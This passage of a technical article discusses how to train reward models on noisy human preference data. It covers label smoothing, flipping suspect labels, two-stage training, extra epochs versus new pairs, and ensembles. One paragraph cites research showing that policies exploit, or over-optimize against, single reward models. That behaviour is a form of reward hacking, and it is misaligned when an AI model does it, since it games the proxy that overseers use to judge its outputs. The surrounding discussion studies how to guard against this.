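Label smoothing keeps margins from growing without limit. It does little about wrong labels, because a mislabeled pair with a margin of −3 still produces almost as large a gradient as it would without smoothing, and the model still learns to rank the pair as the labeler did. If a model is only overconfident, dividing its scores by a constant after training has much the same effect as smoothing.

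Smoothing can also make a one-epoch model underconfident. If 16% of labels go against the majority and the model hasn't memorized any of them, the best margin is only about 1.6. Smoothing with $\alpha=0.1$ lowers it to about 1.2, which leaves the rankings the same but makes the probabilities less accurate.

Smoothing needs no extra compute, but the published results give little reason to expect it to improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared training without smoothing to training with smoothing at $\alpha=0.1$, using LoRA for two epochs in both cases. On 8,000 held-out pairs, smoothing lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 71.5% with 400,000 training pairs, and from 68.8% to 68.5% with 40,000. On RewardBench, with the smaller training set, it lowered the score of a 2-billion-parameter model by 3.4 points and raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 3.9 points.

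Even these results may not show the effect of smoothing. The loss printed in the paper's appendix uses the same margin in both terms, so it simplifies to 0.8 times the ordinary loss, and an Adam-type optimizer almost cancels that scaling. The comparison is valid if the formula is a misprint, but if the training code followed it, the "smoothed" models were in effect trained with the ordinary loss, and the differences of three or four points on RewardBench are due to chance.

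### Correcting only the suspect labels

A more selective approach is to find the labels that are probably wrong and change only those. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried this at Fudan University with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They used Anthropic's set of about 170,000 human comparisons and held out a tenth for validation.

They first trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they averaged the ten margins and called the result the preference strength. A negative value means that, on average, the models scored the rejected response higher, even though they had trained on the opposite label. This happened for about 25% of the training pairs. In one, someone asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", the rejected one is a paragraph of sensible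 advice, and the average margin is −5.86.

A quarter is a plausible share of minority labels for this collection. Wang and colleagues cite an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If all comparisons are equally difficult, as assumed earlier for InstructGPT, this level of agreement means that 24% or 25% of labels go against the majority, though the close match is probably partly luck.

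To check the votes, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, sorted these by preference strength and divided them into groups of 500.

| Preference strength of the group | Agreement between original label and GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Highest | 95.6% |
| Near zero | 54.4% |
| Lowest | 16.4% |

In the lowest group, reversing every label would raise agreement with GPT-4 to 83.6%. Where the average is near zero, reversing the labels would not help, because they agree with GPT-4 only about half the time. The sign of the average is therefore a poor rule for deciding which labels to flip, and the researchers flipped only the lowest 10% in their main comparison. A developer could instead set each soft label to the agreement rate measured for its group, such as 0.54 near zero and 0.16 at the bottom.

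They also trained a separate model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths made them useful for training. This shows that those labels contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, but it doesn't by itself show that they are mistakes, because the vote selected them for contradicting that pattern.

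The experiments give some of the clearest evidence that contradictory labels cause the harm from longer training. With all the original labels, validation accuracy peaked at around step 4,500 and then declined. At 32 pairs per update, one epoch takes about 4,800 steps, so the peak came near the end of the first pass. Accuracy did not fall with further training when the data included only the pairs with the highest preference strength. However, on the strongest tenth alone, training loss quickly approached zero while validation loss rose, and soft labels improved the result. Removing contradictory labels apparently protected the rankings but did not keep the margins from growing too large.

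On the full data set, the researchers compared plain training with four variants. Two flipped the labels of the 10% of pairs with the lowest preference strength, and one of these also added an offset to the loss based on that strength. The third added only the offset. The fourth combined the offset with label smoothing for every pair whose strength was below zero. The three variants that changed labels performed steadily on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels and on the pairs where those two sets of labels agreed.

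However, plain training peaked higher on the original validation labels than the variants that changed labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on noise, but the model could not have memorized the labels of validation pairs it had never seen. It must have learned tendencies that the annotators share, which could be common mistakes or real preferences that GPT-4's judgments don't reflect. A developer who wants to predict these annotators' choices would keep the original labels, while one who trusts GPT-4's judgments more would correct them.

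Policies trained with PPO give some support for correction. A version of GPT-4 compared their answers with those of a policy trained on the plain reward model. On 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, three of the four variants won 59–69% of the comparisons and lost at most 10%, while the fourth mostly tied. On 100 ordinary prompts, the variants won 20–28% and lost 16–21%, which is little or no improvement. The judge came from the same model family as the model that checked the labels, so it may favor the same kinds of answers.

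If each of the ten voting models trains for one epoch and then scores every training pair, the vote takes about 13 epochs' worth of compute before the final model starts training. A developer could instead split the data into five parts, train five models on four parts each, and have each model judge the part it hasn't trained on. That takes a little over four epochs' worth of compute, and no model votes on a label it may have memorized. But each pair gets only one vote, so the result is noisier.

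People can vote as well. For preference data on tool use, Cohere took the majority verdict of at least three annotators, according to *Command A*. If one annotator picks the majority's response 84% of the time, three independent annotators reach it by vote with probability

$$0.84^3+3\times 0.84^2\times 0.16\approx 0.93$$

This cuts the share of minority labels from 16% to 7% but triples the cost of labeling. Spending the same money to label three times as many pairs may be worth more.

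### Two stages without repeats

Cohere's developers trained their reward model in two stages on different data because of the collapse they saw in a second epoch. The order and settings of the stages are unusual, and *Command A* gives few reasons for them, so the explanations here are inferences.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | About 4 million, lower quality | About 350,000, high quality |
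| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |
| Peak learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Updates, at one pass and one pair per sample | About 3,900 | About 21,900 |

The large first batch helps when labels are unreliable. If a fifth of all labels are wrong, the share of wrong labels in a batch of 1,024 typically varies by about one percentage point, so the errors partly cancel in every update. In a batch of 16 it varies by about ten points, and some updates would follow mostly bad labels. Averaging reduces only random errors, so a larger batch doesn't help if the reward models that relabeled these samples all favor long answers.

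The developers gave their best data extra weight without showing it to the model twice. They put it last, and later updates can overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. The lower learning rate in the second stage limits how much of the first stage is lost. But the batches are also much smaller, so the ratio of learning rate to batch size is almost five times as high as in the first stage, and each good pair has more influence on the weights. If both stages used the same type of schedule, the second accounted for about 30% of the learning rate summed over the run, with only 8% of the samples.

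The soft labels limit how large the margins grow. With a label of 0.999 for the most trusted pairs, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log 999$, or about 6.9. The model can still be very confident about these pairs, but raising the margin beyond that point increases the loss. With a label of 0.5 for a tie, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so the model also learns from ties, which the InstructGPT team discarded.

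Cohere also packed several pairs into each training sequence, used a mask to keep them from influencing one another, and spread them evenly so that each pair contributed equally to the loss. The model scored 92.7% on RewardBench and averaged 72.3% on RMB, another test for reward models. These results are respectable, but Cohere published no run with only one stage, with hard labels or with equal batch sizes, so we can't tell which choice mattered. The recipe also requires a large second pool of comparisons and several existing reward models to relabel it, which a smaller team may not have.

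### New pairs compared with a second epoch

A second epoch takes as much compute as one pass over twice as many pairs, so a fair test compares its gain with the gain from doubling the data.

In a classic 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion weights, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each doubling of the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

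Results from Yang and colleagues (2024) imply a similar rate for general chat data. Accuracy on their held-out pairs rose from 66.1% with 8,000 training pairs to 68.8% with 40,000 and 72.1% with 400,000, a gain of 1.2 points per doubling over the first range and 1.0 over the second. Both studies used older base models, so these figures are only a starting point for predicting a current model's gains.

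If a doubling is worth 1.1 points, a second epoch that changes accuracy by $g$ points has the same effect as changing the number of pairs from $N$ to

$$N_{\text{equivalent}}=N\cdot 2^{\,g/1.1}$$

| Change in accuracy from the second epoch | Equivalent change in the number of pairs |
|---|---|
| +1.1 points | +100% |
| +0.5 points | +37% |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 points | −27% |
| −1.1 points | −50% |
| −2 points | −72% |

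With 50,000 pairs, a second epoch that gains half a point helps as much as adding about 18,500 new comparisons, which makes it worthwhile if labels are expensive and compute is cheap. A decline of half a point wastes over a quarter of the labeling budget, even though it looks small on a graph.

Repeating pairs should not normally help more than adding the same number of new ones. If a second epoch improves the model clearly more than doubling the data usually does, the model was probably undertrained after the first epoch, as may have happened in the runs with low learning rates in *RewardBench 2*.

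Developers can measure the rate for their own data by training for one epoch on a quarter, a half and all of their pairs, with the learning rate tuned for each. Before tuning, the three runs together take as much compute as 1.75 epochs on the full data. The validation set has to be large. If two models disagree on 10% of the pairs, detecting a difference of 1.1 points 80% of the time takes about 6,500 pairs scored by both models.

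A third way to use the same training compute is to train a larger model. At the rates from 2020, doubling the model's size helped as much as tripling the data. But a model twice as large needs about twice as much compute to score each response, which adds up over a long reinforcement-learning run. It may also memorize slightly more, as Verhoeven and colleagues found.

### Averaging several models

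Two reward models trained on the same pairs in different orders make partly different errors on new responses. Averaging their scores cancels some of these errors, including accidental side effects of memorized labels. Yang and colleagues averaged the scores of three models trained with different random seeds. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 72.1% to 72.8% with 400,000 training pairs, and from 68.8% to 69.9% with 40,000. The gain with 40,000 pairs is about what doubling the data would bring, but using three models takes three times as much compute for both training and scoring. The researchers didn't vary the number of epochs, so they didn't test whether averaging makes longer training safe.

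A better-known study of ensembles, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), trained groups of five reward models for five epochs each on simulated labels. Policies did better when they optimized the lowest of the five scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, than when they optimized a single model's score. Validation loss didn't predict which single models a policy would exploit. In one group, policies exploited models with lower losses but not the model with the highest loss. The differences in loss were small, but the result suggests that ensembles shouldn't be treated as a cure for overfitting, or validation loss as a test for overoptimization.

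Averaging the weights of several models into one would avoid the extra computation of scoring with each model. Cohere averaged versions of its multilingual chat model that differed only in random seed. *Command A* reports a slight improvement after supervised training and none after preference tuning, and doesn't mention trying the method on the reward model.

Another option is to keep the original output layer and continue training it to predict the text of chosen responses. With 40,000 training pairs, this raised the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' model on held-out pairs from 68.8% to 71.5%.

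### Choosing a remedy

The table starts from what a developer might observe in a run. The costs are additions to one ordinary epoch.

| Sign | Remedy to try | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss rises while accuracy stays level | Fixed label smoothing, or rescaling the scores | Almost none |
| Accuracy falls, and many of the pairs ranked against their labels look mislabeled | Smoothing or flipping the suspect labels | About 4 to 13 epochs of compute |
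| Annotators often disagree about the same pair | Majority vote of three people | Twice as many labels again |
| A large, unreliable pool of comparisons is available beside a small, good one | Two stages, with the good data last | Relabeling and training on the large pool |
| Accuracy is still rising with the amount of data | New pairs in place of a second epoch | Labels, and compute equal to the second epoch |
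| Accuracy has levelled off with more data but rises with model size | A larger model | Compute, in training and in every later use |
| Models with different seeds disagree on many new pairs | Averaging the scores of three models | Two more training runs, and three times the scoring |
| Accuracy holds on familiar data but is poor on a new source | An added text-prediction loss | A small amount of compute per step |
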